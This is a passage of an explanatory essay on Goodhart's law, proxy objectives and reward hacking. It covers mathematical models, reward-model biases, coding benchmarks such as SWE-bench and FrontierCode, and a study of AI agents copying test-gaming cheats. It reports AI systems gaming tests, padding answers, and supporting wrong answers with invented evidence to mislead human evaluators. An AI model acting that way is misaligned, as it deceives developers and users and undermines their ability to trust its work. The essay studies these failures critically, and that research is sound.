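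When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If bombers always go to whichever of two roads the trucks used the night before, and the drivers switch roads every night, the bombers will always be on the wrong road. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a broad family of learning algorithms can reach a form of stability in many more settings. These algorithms do nearly as well over time as the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. The result makes stable rules easier to find, but not necessarily better.

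Even the rule that predicts best may not lead to the best outcomes. In an example adapted from a coin toss in Perdomo and colleagues, 60% of a group of borrowers would miss a payment if the bank forecast 50%. Each point the bank adds to its forecast raises the true rate by 0.3 points, because the bank charges them more. Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 60%, then 63%, and eventually to about 64.3%, where it matches the true rate. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 75%, which raises the true rate to 67.5%. Its error is smaller because outcomes are easier to predict when the true rate is further from 50%. A bank that chose its forecast by squared error would therefore choose 75%, even though this causes more missed payments than a forecast of 64.3%.

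### Keeping the profile secret

Keeping the rule secret is an obvious defence if people change their behaviour because they know it. Suppose families think there is a 50% chance that the school counts books. Buying enough books is then worth $200 to them instead of $400, so they will buy at most 19. With a minimum of 101 books, the number of families who buy their way in falls from 195 to 95.

Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from the decisions, but they accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. In Laos, the sensors' camouflage was only partly effective. A North Vietnamese general said his side could recognise aircraft planting sensors because they dived at a shallower angle than bombers and their loads fell more slowly. A principal could also reveal part of the rule by publishing a shortlist of possible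 rules that includes the real one. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that choosing the best shortlist is NP-hard in general.

Secrecy also affects bystanders, who can't reliably avoid matching a profile unless they know what it is. Villagers can avoid a minefield if it is fenced and marked, but people in Pakistan who didn't know which gatherings looked suspicious had reason to avoid them all. Militants had a stronger motive than villagers to study past strikes, and a network for sharing what they learned, so secrecy may have hindered bystanders more than militants in avoiding strikes.

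Secrecy also makes errors harder to contest. A rejected family can show that the school miscounted their books if its rule is public, but if the rule is secret, they can't tell whether the school miscounted or never looked at books. The Al Jazeera bureau chief whom the NSA's slides described as a member of al-Qaeda could deny it publicly only because someone had leaked the slides. A judge or inspector who saw a profile in confidence could catch some of its faults without warning the targets, but would still need to hear from the people it flagged.

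## What changes when a machine optimises for the features

A targeting profile sorts cases that already exist. An air force that watches for large gatherings doesn't organise them. An optimiser searches for the actions or outputs that score highest on its objective, so it can create new cases. The parents who bought unread books to get their children into school were optimising on a small scale, but each family stopped once it had enough to get a place, whereas a machine built to maximise the number of books would keep buying them.

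Rare scoring errors can matter much more when a machine searches for high scores. Suppose a program marks written answers and mistakes a worthless answer for an excellent one once in a million. A teacher who uses it to mark 1,000 essays will almost certainly never see this mistake. But an optimiser that searches 100 million possible answers will find about 100 worthless answers that the program marks as excellent. If any of them gets a higher mark than every good answer, the optimiser will submit a worthless answer every time.

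The base-rate calculations therefore don't apply to an optimiser. They assume a fixed population, such as 55 million phones, whereas an optimiser in effect chooses its own. Flawed features are still a problem, because a score that doesn't distinguish good work from bad will mislead an optimiser at least as badly as it misleads a sorter. False labels are still a problem too. AI developers often train a reward model to score an AI system's outputs as people would, then use it to train that system. The reward model learns its raters' mistakes along with their good judgements. Gaming also persists in a different form, because the system in training now games the score as the families did, and no outsider has to learn the rule first.

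In Gaza, lowering the threshold probably added mistakes. With an optimiser, raising the threshold can add them instead, because the optimiser pushes scores up and its highest-scoring outputs may be the least trustworthy. Whether they are depends on how large the errors in the score can get and which outputs have them.

### Goodhart's law with ordinary errors

Economists and computer scientists call this problem Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1975 remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern popularised. In the simplest mathematical model, the law is only partly true.

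Suppose an output's score is the sum of its true value to the principal and an error:

score = value + error

Value and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. If their variances are *a* and *b*, then for outputs with a score of *s*:

expected value = *s* × *a* / (*a* + *b*)

When the variances are equal, value and error play identical roles in the sum, so on average each accounts for half of any score. An output that scores 2 has an expected value of 1, and an output that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. The score overstates the second output's value by more, but the second output is still better in expectation.

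Suppose both variances are 1. If an optimiser picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random outputs, its choice has an average value of about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the score had no errors. With a million outputs, the figures are about 3.4 and 4.9. The errors reduce the principal's possible gain by about 30% however many outputs the optimiser searches, though searching more outputs still raises the average value of its choice.

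The principal loses much of the ability to tell the best outputs apart. The correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all outputs, but only about 0.23 among those that score above 5. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart because the expected value keeps rising even as the score becomes less informative.

Value can fall even with normally distributed errors if worse outputs tend to have higher errors. If *c* is the covariance between value and error, the fraction in the formula becomes (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*). With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each extra point of score lowers value by a quarter of a point on average. This might happen with a marker so impressed by length that the emptiest essays get the highest marks. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude such cases by assuming that value varies more than error. That may be reasonable for a carefully designed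 score, but a principal who can't observe value can't easily check this.

### When large errors are common

Independent errors do little harm in this model because very large ones almost never happen. With a variance of 1, about one output in 740 has a value above 3, but only one in a billion has a value above 6, and normally distributed errors become rare just as quickly. Some quantities have heavy tails, meaning extreme cases are much more common. Suppose one error in 740 is still above 3, but doubling the size of an error makes it only four times rarer. About one output in 3,000 then has an error above 6, so a score above 6 is far more likely to come from a large error than from good work.

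| Minimum score | Average value above it, normal errors | Average value above it, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 6.1 | 0.2 |

With a minimum score of 3, the heavy-tailed score is a slightly better guide. A principal who compared the two scores at that threshold would choose the heavy-tailed one, but it would become the worse guide once the optimiser improved.

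Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If value and error are independent and the error has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the minimum score rises, the expected value of the outputs above it approaches the average for all outputs, so selecting for very high scores eventually does no better than choosing at random. If the error has a light enough tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value instead grows without limit.

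*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which raising the score further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The result of Kwa and colleagues, though described as "catastrophic", is an example of the weak form, because value only returns to its starting level.

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example of the strong form by giving the least valuable outputs the largest errors. As the score rises, the expected value approaches zero, the lowest value possible in their example. In one version, raising the minimum score tenfold divides the expected value by about 100. In another, where extreme errors are rarer, the same increase divides it by about 1,000, because an output has to be even worse to get such a large error. Heavy-tailed errors are therefore not always more dangerous than lighter-tailed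 ones.

Developers who train a language model with a reward model often add a penalty for straying from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The trained model could behave like the original almost all the time but occasionally produce an output with an enormous score. If a share *c*/*t* of outputs score above *t*, they add about *c* to the average score, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as *t* grows. Capping the score would prevent this.

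Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores two open reward models gave to thousands of texts were consistent with light tails. Such models may therefore not fail in this way, though the researchers warn that later sources of reward could have heavier tails. They also think that error and value are probably not independent in practice, and most of their reassuring results assume independence.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

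An objective can fail without any random error if it omits something the principal cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal whose goal depends on several attributes of the world, where more of each is better. The objective includes only some of these attributes, and the score rises with each one it includes. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a lowest possible level.

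They proved that if the system settles on the highest-scoring state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest level. If one of these attributes were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little without affecting the score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The score would then rise, so the original state can't have been the highest-scoring one.

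Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). The principal values their sum, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose that both start at 3, and that a system maximises happiness alone because nobody can measure beauty. It might take this path:

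| Happiness | Beauty | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The total rises at first, while the system uses up spare resources, and then falls well below where it started. Happiness rises at every step, so the principal would not see the decline in the score.

How bad the result gets depends on how low beauty can fall. If it could fall to −100, the system would push it there to gain less than 0.08 in happiness, and the total would be about −96. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem shows more generally that, under certain conditions, optimising any incomplete objective eventually takes the principal's total below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The main condition is roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible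 or very bad.

Neth objects that the theorem depends heavily on how far attributes can fall. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The theorem also excludes any goal with a limit on how bad things can get, although optimisation can clearly harm those goals too.

Neth's simpler replacement condition is that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. When this condition holds, maximising the objective will eventually make things worse than they are now. A start at 3 and 3 meets the condition, but a start at 2 and 2 doesn't. The result covers only the long run, so a principal can't use it to predict how soon the harm will come.

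These results also assume a system with enough control over the world to drive down the attributes its objective omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommendation system whose designers value ad revenue, good engagement, varied content and the community's well-being, but reward only revenue and engagement. In their simulation, the total value to the designers rises, levels off and then falls quickly. A real recommendation system can make a feed less varied, but it has much less control over a community's well-being.

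If a system could hold every omitted attribute steady, any gain in a suitable score would benefit the principal. But its designers would have to protect attributes they hadn't listed. The principal could instead keep revising the objective to name whatever currently matters most. Neth points out that this requires measuring every attribute and how much it matters, and a principal who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Neth considers it more realistic to stop optimising when things start getting worse, though the principal may notice the decline late.

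*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests testing for omissions by holding some proxies back from training and checking whether the system also does well on those. This test can reveal that the system neglects an attribute only if somebody has a proxy for that attribute.

### Rewarding the means

An objective can also go wrong by including too much, if it rewards something that the principal values only as a step towards something else. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) use an example with three states to show how much damage this can do. A system spends most of its time in an ordinary state, with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward *M* and leads straight back to the ordinary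 state.

Suppose *M* is 100 and ε is 1%. A system that always tries to move on reaches the goal about once every 102 steps and earns an average of 0.97 per step. To encourage progress, the designers set the reward for the intermediate state at 5, a twentieth of the goal's. Under this mistaken reward, staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, while going on to the goal earns an average of about 1.03. An optimiser therefore stays, and the principal gets −1 at every step, the worst possible average.

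With the intermediate reward at a twentieth of *M*, this happens whenever ε is below 1/19, or about 5%. Marklund and colleagues proved that no matter how slightly the reward mixes means with ends, the principal still gets −1 if *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The example is so sensitive to small mistakes because the system can rarely return to the goal but can stay at the step before it indefinitely.

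Features often mark the means to an end because a principal can usually observe progress sooner than success. A drone operator might see men travel to a training camp, but not the attack they might carry out a year later. If a system that only sorts people counts a visit to the camp as an attack, the damage is limited, because it will flag some of the wrong people but won't cause anyone to stay at the camp.

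Rewards learned from people's choices have the same problem. Marklund and colleagues imagine that Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that wrongly infers she enjoys them will cook more vegetables, when she would have preferred a healthier ice cream.

A common reward-learning method assumes that people compare short sequences of events only by the rewards within them, but people also consider what each sequence will lead to. If they do this when comparing single steps, the method learns each state's long-run worth, plus a constant, instead of its reward. In the three-state example with ε at 1%, an optimiser then gets stuck in the intermediate state whenever *M* is above about 1.01.

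Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In the usual treatment, patients practise resisting a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. A system that had learned its reward from professional therapists' sessions might have a patient resist for one minute over and over, because a cured patient would leave and bring no further reward. The researchers grant that the provider would notice and fix this fault, though another rewarded step might then take its place. The theorem about slight mixing applies only to the three-state example, but agents in the video game Montezuma's Revenge behaved similarly, climbing a ladder on the way to a key and then staying on the top rung.

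### How likely is a catastrophe?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that judge outcomes but not the actions that led to them. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set no higher than what an untrained system would achieve. They argue that the danger comes from competence. An untrained program in charge of an electricity grid's software would probably never get a change accepted. A very capable one rewarded for fewer outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and rewrite the simulator that tests its code.

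They then ask how much information about the principal's goal a safe objective must contain. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least:

*D* / *p*

Here *p* is the highest average chance that a capable system could bring about any one outcome, and *D* grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by *p* matters because most safe outcomes a designer might describe will turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to describe many. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes.

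The conclusion is sensitive to these guesses. If the safety threshold is 0.5 on their scale and optimising an arbitrary objective would lead to a result of about 0.01, *D* is only about 2.3 bits. Even if *p* is one in a billion, the minimum is then about 290 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone. This is only a lower bound, so the real requirement could be far higher, but with these numbers the theorem wouldn't show that a safe objective is impractical.

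The theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives no information about any other. A designer who had ruled out a blackout on Monday would have to rule out one on Tuesday separately. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting what is learned about one outcome apply to a group of similar outcomes, but to nothing outside it. They argue that the requirement could remain just as large. Human preferences surely have more structure than that, and they leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

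In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask whether an objective could pass a strict test of accuracy and still lead to the worst possible outcome. Their smallest example is a railway junction where a system sets the switches for two trains.

| Setting | Value to people | Value in the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
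| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The objective is right about three of the four settings. Someone who used it to judge random settings would be wrong a quarter of the time, but an optimiser would crash the trains every time. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and an objective that was wrong about just one of them could still cause a crash.

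Cross and colleagues proved that when the possible states form a continuous range, no test that accepts less than perfect accuracy can exclude every such objective. They took the true values and added, at the worst state, a spike of high value so narrow that a test would almost never sample it.

Naming every attribute doesn't solve the problem either, because the objective may trade the attributes off differently than the principal would. A restaurant's AI system might count both meals served and customer satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Optimising such an objective still leads to an efficient state, in which no attribute could rise without another falling. The result can therefore be very bad only if people consider an efficient state very bad.

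Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their paper proves only that catastrophic objectives exist. They call the objective with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. They can't estimate how likely training is to produce a catastrophic objective, because that would require knowing how often training produces each possible objective.

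*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related doubt about arguments for AI catastrophe. It grants that misaligned goals may be hard to detect, but argues that no existing example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what those arguments require, and that many of the examples use very simple systems. It adds that any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake. But understanding a mistake doesn't prevent it if the objective rewards it. The railway system could be able to explain that people dislike crashes and still score highest by causing one. That understanding would be more useful if designers could build it into the objective.

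Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a more cautious conclusion in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They point out that limited data and computing power prevent training from satisfying any objective exactly, so a system's behaviour would depart somewhat even from a perfect objective. They want a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can tell beforehand when more of it will become harmful. They argue but do not prove that harm is plausibly the default. In the model with independent normal errors, further optimisation never becomes harmful.

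Marklund and colleagues proved that, in their model, optimising even an objective that contains very little information about the principal's goal can be better than not optimising at all, as long as a penalty keeps the system close enough to its starting behaviour. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, systems that choose at random from, say, the top 1% of actions instead of taking the best one. This can make any kind of action at most 100 times as common as it is among ordinary actions. If a marking program overrates one ordinary answer in a million, a quantiliser would submit such an answer at most once in 10,000 attempts, where a full optimiser might submit one every time. But the quantiliser would pass up nearly all of the very best answers, and it would give much less protection if one ordinary answer in a hundred were overrated.

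## What happens when AI systems are trained on observable features

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. First, the model learns to predict text. Then the developers score many of its outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They may want honest and useful answers, but the scores depend on features that a program can detect. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys three sources of such scores: reward models trained on people's preferences, other AI models acting as judges, and automatic checks such as software tests. A judge often uses a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

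| Source of the score | What the developer wants | What earns points | How the two part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A true and helpful answer | Whatever raters' favourite answers had in common | Padding and flattery can score well |
| Rubric and AI judge | An answer an expert would approve | Each listed point that the judge finds | An answer can cover every point and still mislead |
| Automatic test | Software that works and that others can maintain | Correct results on a few chosen inputs | A program can be right on those inputs only, or be unreadable |

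Wang and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" for cases where training raises the score but makes the outputs worse by the developer's own standard. They suggest this happens because every scoring method reduces a complicated goal to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. For example, a weak judge might give full marks to both a valid proof and a fabricated one, and the fabricated proof takes less work to produce.

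### Length as a sign of quality

To build a reward model, developers show raters two answers to the same question and record which one they prefer. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score *r* and assumes that:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that leads by two points should win about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

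The data record which answer won, but not why. Longer answers are over-represented among the winners, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, so a reward model can learn to use length as a proxy for quality. The same paper lists other features that raise scores in current reward models, including overconfidence, agreement with the user and invented supporting details. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs to the list.

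Longer answers are sometimes better, so a preference for them isn't always a mistake. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favor length itself by pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and changing only the length of the correct answer. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often whatever its length. All the reward models in the study failed this test. An older one did no better than chance when the answers had their original lengths, but usually chose the correct answer when it was long. Newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes had the opposite bias and scored short wrong answers higher than correct ones.

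*PIKA* (2025) found a weaker effect of length in 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The winning answers were only 7.5% longer on average than the losing ones. The longest answer won for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length would explain about 10% of the variation in scores.

These figures support the paper's conclusion that length was not the main influence on the choice among five existing answers. They give less reason to dismiss the influence of length in training, where a model can keep making its answers longer. If adding a paragraph is easier than getting a fact right, even a small bonus for length may have a large effect.

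*BiasReducer* (2026) describes a test set of answer pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favours length will do badly on these pairs. But one that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score, so the test set can't detect the preference for shorter answers that *One Bias After Another* found in newer models. *BiasReducer* also uses two other benchmarks.

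*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so correcting for one of them redirects training towards the others. If a developer deducts points only for length, for example, the model being trained might gain them back by sounding more confident.

### More convincing but no more correct

People's ratings can also become less accurate as a model gets better at earning high ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training with a reward model built from people's preferences. The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct, and compared these judgments with the true answers.

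After the training, evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the models were no better at the tasks. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programs. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try.

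A developer who looked only at approval would have concluded that the training had worked. This problem is more serious than a preference for bold text, which a developer can measure and correct for, because here the training rewarded the evaluators' belief that an answer was correct. Evaluators who had more time or knew the right answers would presumably have accepted fewer mistakes, but careful ratings are expensive, so developers rely on quick ones.

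### Rubrics

Developers can read a rubric, which is an advantage over a reward model. If the rubric gives no credit for accuracy, someone can notice and add a criterion for it.

Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing everything it should leave out. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues of training with rubrics, in which criteria that reward the presence of something made up 90.2% of the total weight. Among answers to the same question, longer ones met more of these criteria, but not more of the criteria that reward the absence of something. The models' answers grew longer during training, even though no reward model had taught them that people like long answers.

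Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives one point for each of nine relevant drug interactions and one point for inventing none. A careful answer that lists seven real interactions gets 8 out of 10. An answer that lists all nine, plus four imaginary ones, gets 9. A patient would be much better off with the first answer. Giving three points for inventing none would reverse the order, but the developer has to think of this before training or notice the imaginary interactions afterwards.

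An AI judge also has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Wang and colleagues point out that the model in training can learn to exploit the judge's blind spots and its preference for certain wording. If the two models were trained on similar text, they may well share some mistakes, and the judge will then tend to miss those mistakes in the other model's answers.

### CoinRun and the right reward

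A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which was what the researchers wanted it to do, but in every training level the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

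During training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end always earned the same reward, so training did not favour the first goal over the second. The agent had learned a profile of where coins are. The NSA's courier detector had a similar weakness, because it could learn only from what seven known phones had in common.

Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation, the usual name for what happened in CoinRun, among the terms closely related to reward hacking. The two can look alike, but a developer can tell them apart by continuing to compute the reward in the new setting. The CoinRun agent's reward falls when it misses the coin, so the developer can detect the mistake from the reward. But if a model pads its answers because a flawed reward model rewards length, its score stays high, and the developer needs some other source of information to detect the problem.

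The remedies differ as well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go to it. More varied examples wouldn't remove a reward model's preference for long answers, because the same raters would favor long answers in the new examples too.

A developer can give a language model a written instruction specifying which of two goals they mean, but nobody could tell the CoinRun agent to fetch the coin. This makes the exact CoinRun mistake less likely, but only if training has taught the model to follow the instruction in cases where ignoring it would earn the same reward.

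### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Programming seems well suited to automatic scoring because a program either produces the right result or doesn't. For about two years, AI companies measured progress with SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI system receives a real report of a bug or missing feature and the project's code. The system writes a change without seeing the tests used to score it. It passes only if the change fixes the reported problem and doesn't break anything else the tests cover.

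OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first is that many tests reject correct work. Engineers reviewed the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used another name would fail. Other tests checked for extra features. In one case the original programmers had fixed three issues at once, and the tests covered all three although the description mentioned only one.

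The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems that OpenAI chose to review, but the 82 problems it represents are still 16% of the whole benchmark. If those 82 can't be solved from the description alone, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

OpenAI's second reason is that models had seen some of the answers. The problems come from public projects, whose code many companies use for training. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was probably added in a later version of the software. A high score could therefore partly reflect memorized answers.

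The tests also make the opposite mistake and accept work that the projects would refuse. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four active maintainers of three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI systems. Maintainers decide which changes to merge, meaning to add to the project's official code. They weren't told whether a person or an AI system had written each change. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they would have turned down roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for the maintainers' own inconsistency. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change.)

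To estimate how inconsistent the maintainers' decisions were, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each AI system's acceptance rate by 68%, so a system with 34% of its changes accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower than the scores from the tests.

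Some of the rejected changes were only badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the reported problem, so passing the tests didn't guarantee even that the program worked. METR found that far more changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests than from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more that passed without solving the problem. This wasn't a steady trend, since the next two models mostly improved in other ways.

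METR notes that the AI systems had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. It thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest system in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do much better.

METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good work. METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and they found wrongly rejected work in only one of 27 problems. But OpenAI deliberately reviewed problems that its model kept failing, and a faulty test can fail a change that is also wrong for other reasons. With only 27 problems, the true rate could also be several times higher than METR found. If tests often reject good changes and also often accept bad ones, the errors partly cancel, and a benchmark could give a reasonable overall score while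 being wrong about many individual changes. The cancellation would not help a system trained on those individual results.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public problems are broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the estimate is right, a model that passes 80.3% of the problems must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Human reviewers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems was that the tests were too easy, so a model can pass some broken problems without cheating or having memorized the answers.

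### Writing down what maintainers want

The coding company Cognition has tried to turn the maintainers' judgement into a profile. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote problems and grading criteria, spending over 40 hours on each problem. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet to score anything. Others add points for qualities such as readable code.

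Several of the criteria cover things that ordinary tests miss. If an AI system writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug. Another check limits which files a change may touch, and an AI judge grades the style. To find gaps before a model does, each problem's writer tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then tries to write a good solution that the criteria would reject.

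One problem requires a new function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was identical, so no test of the program's behaviour could have caught this. But if someone later changed where the new function sends its output, the first line of the warning would go to a different place from the rest. A maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero. Another maintainer might have accepted it with a comment, as METR's 68% figure suggests.

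Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) adds more criteria for things that the instructions imply but don't state. For instance, a report might describe a bug in one part of the code when a similar part nearby has the same bug, and a thorough programmer would fix both. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, while Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. The gap between the two models grew from about 10 points to 28, so the easier profile didn't show most of the difference between them. The new problems are also larger, so the stricter criteria may explain only part of the drop.

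These criteria are strict even by the projects' own standards. In 80% of the problems, Cognition's model solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the original.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, keeps FrontierCode's problems private so that models can't learn them, but this also makes the benchmark hard for outsiders to check. Cognition's announcement also describes one of its main claims in two ways, first as 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro and later as 81% fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks. FrontierCode is probably closer to what maintainers want than a set of tests is, but it is still a profile of observable features, and nobody has shown how well it would measure what maintainers want if developers trained models directly on it.

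### Cheating that spreads once a test accepts it

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent's accepted work becomes an example for the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents, on how this affects cheating. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, usually by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

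Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. All the figures below are for that model, but they come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents could see | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| The problem and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
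| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had examined and nearly always rejected | 34% |

The 44% is striking because these agents had no cheat to copy. One sentence about how acceptance worked was enough to make many of them write code tailored to the test, even though the instructions still forbade it.

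Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. The label does matter, since agents copied identical code much more often when it was marked as accepted. But a teammate's cheat also shows agents how to pass the test. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so the cheat was the only example of code that passed. This may be why most agents copied a cheat even when an automatic label marked it as rejected. Both explanations are probably partly right.

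A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat helped if it came early enough. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed a cheat without a label, compared with 82% when the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. People who run such a team could therefore gain a lot by withholding the label until the code has passed hidden tests, as Vaid recommends.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each. Without warnings, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

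Cheating also carried over to new problems within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

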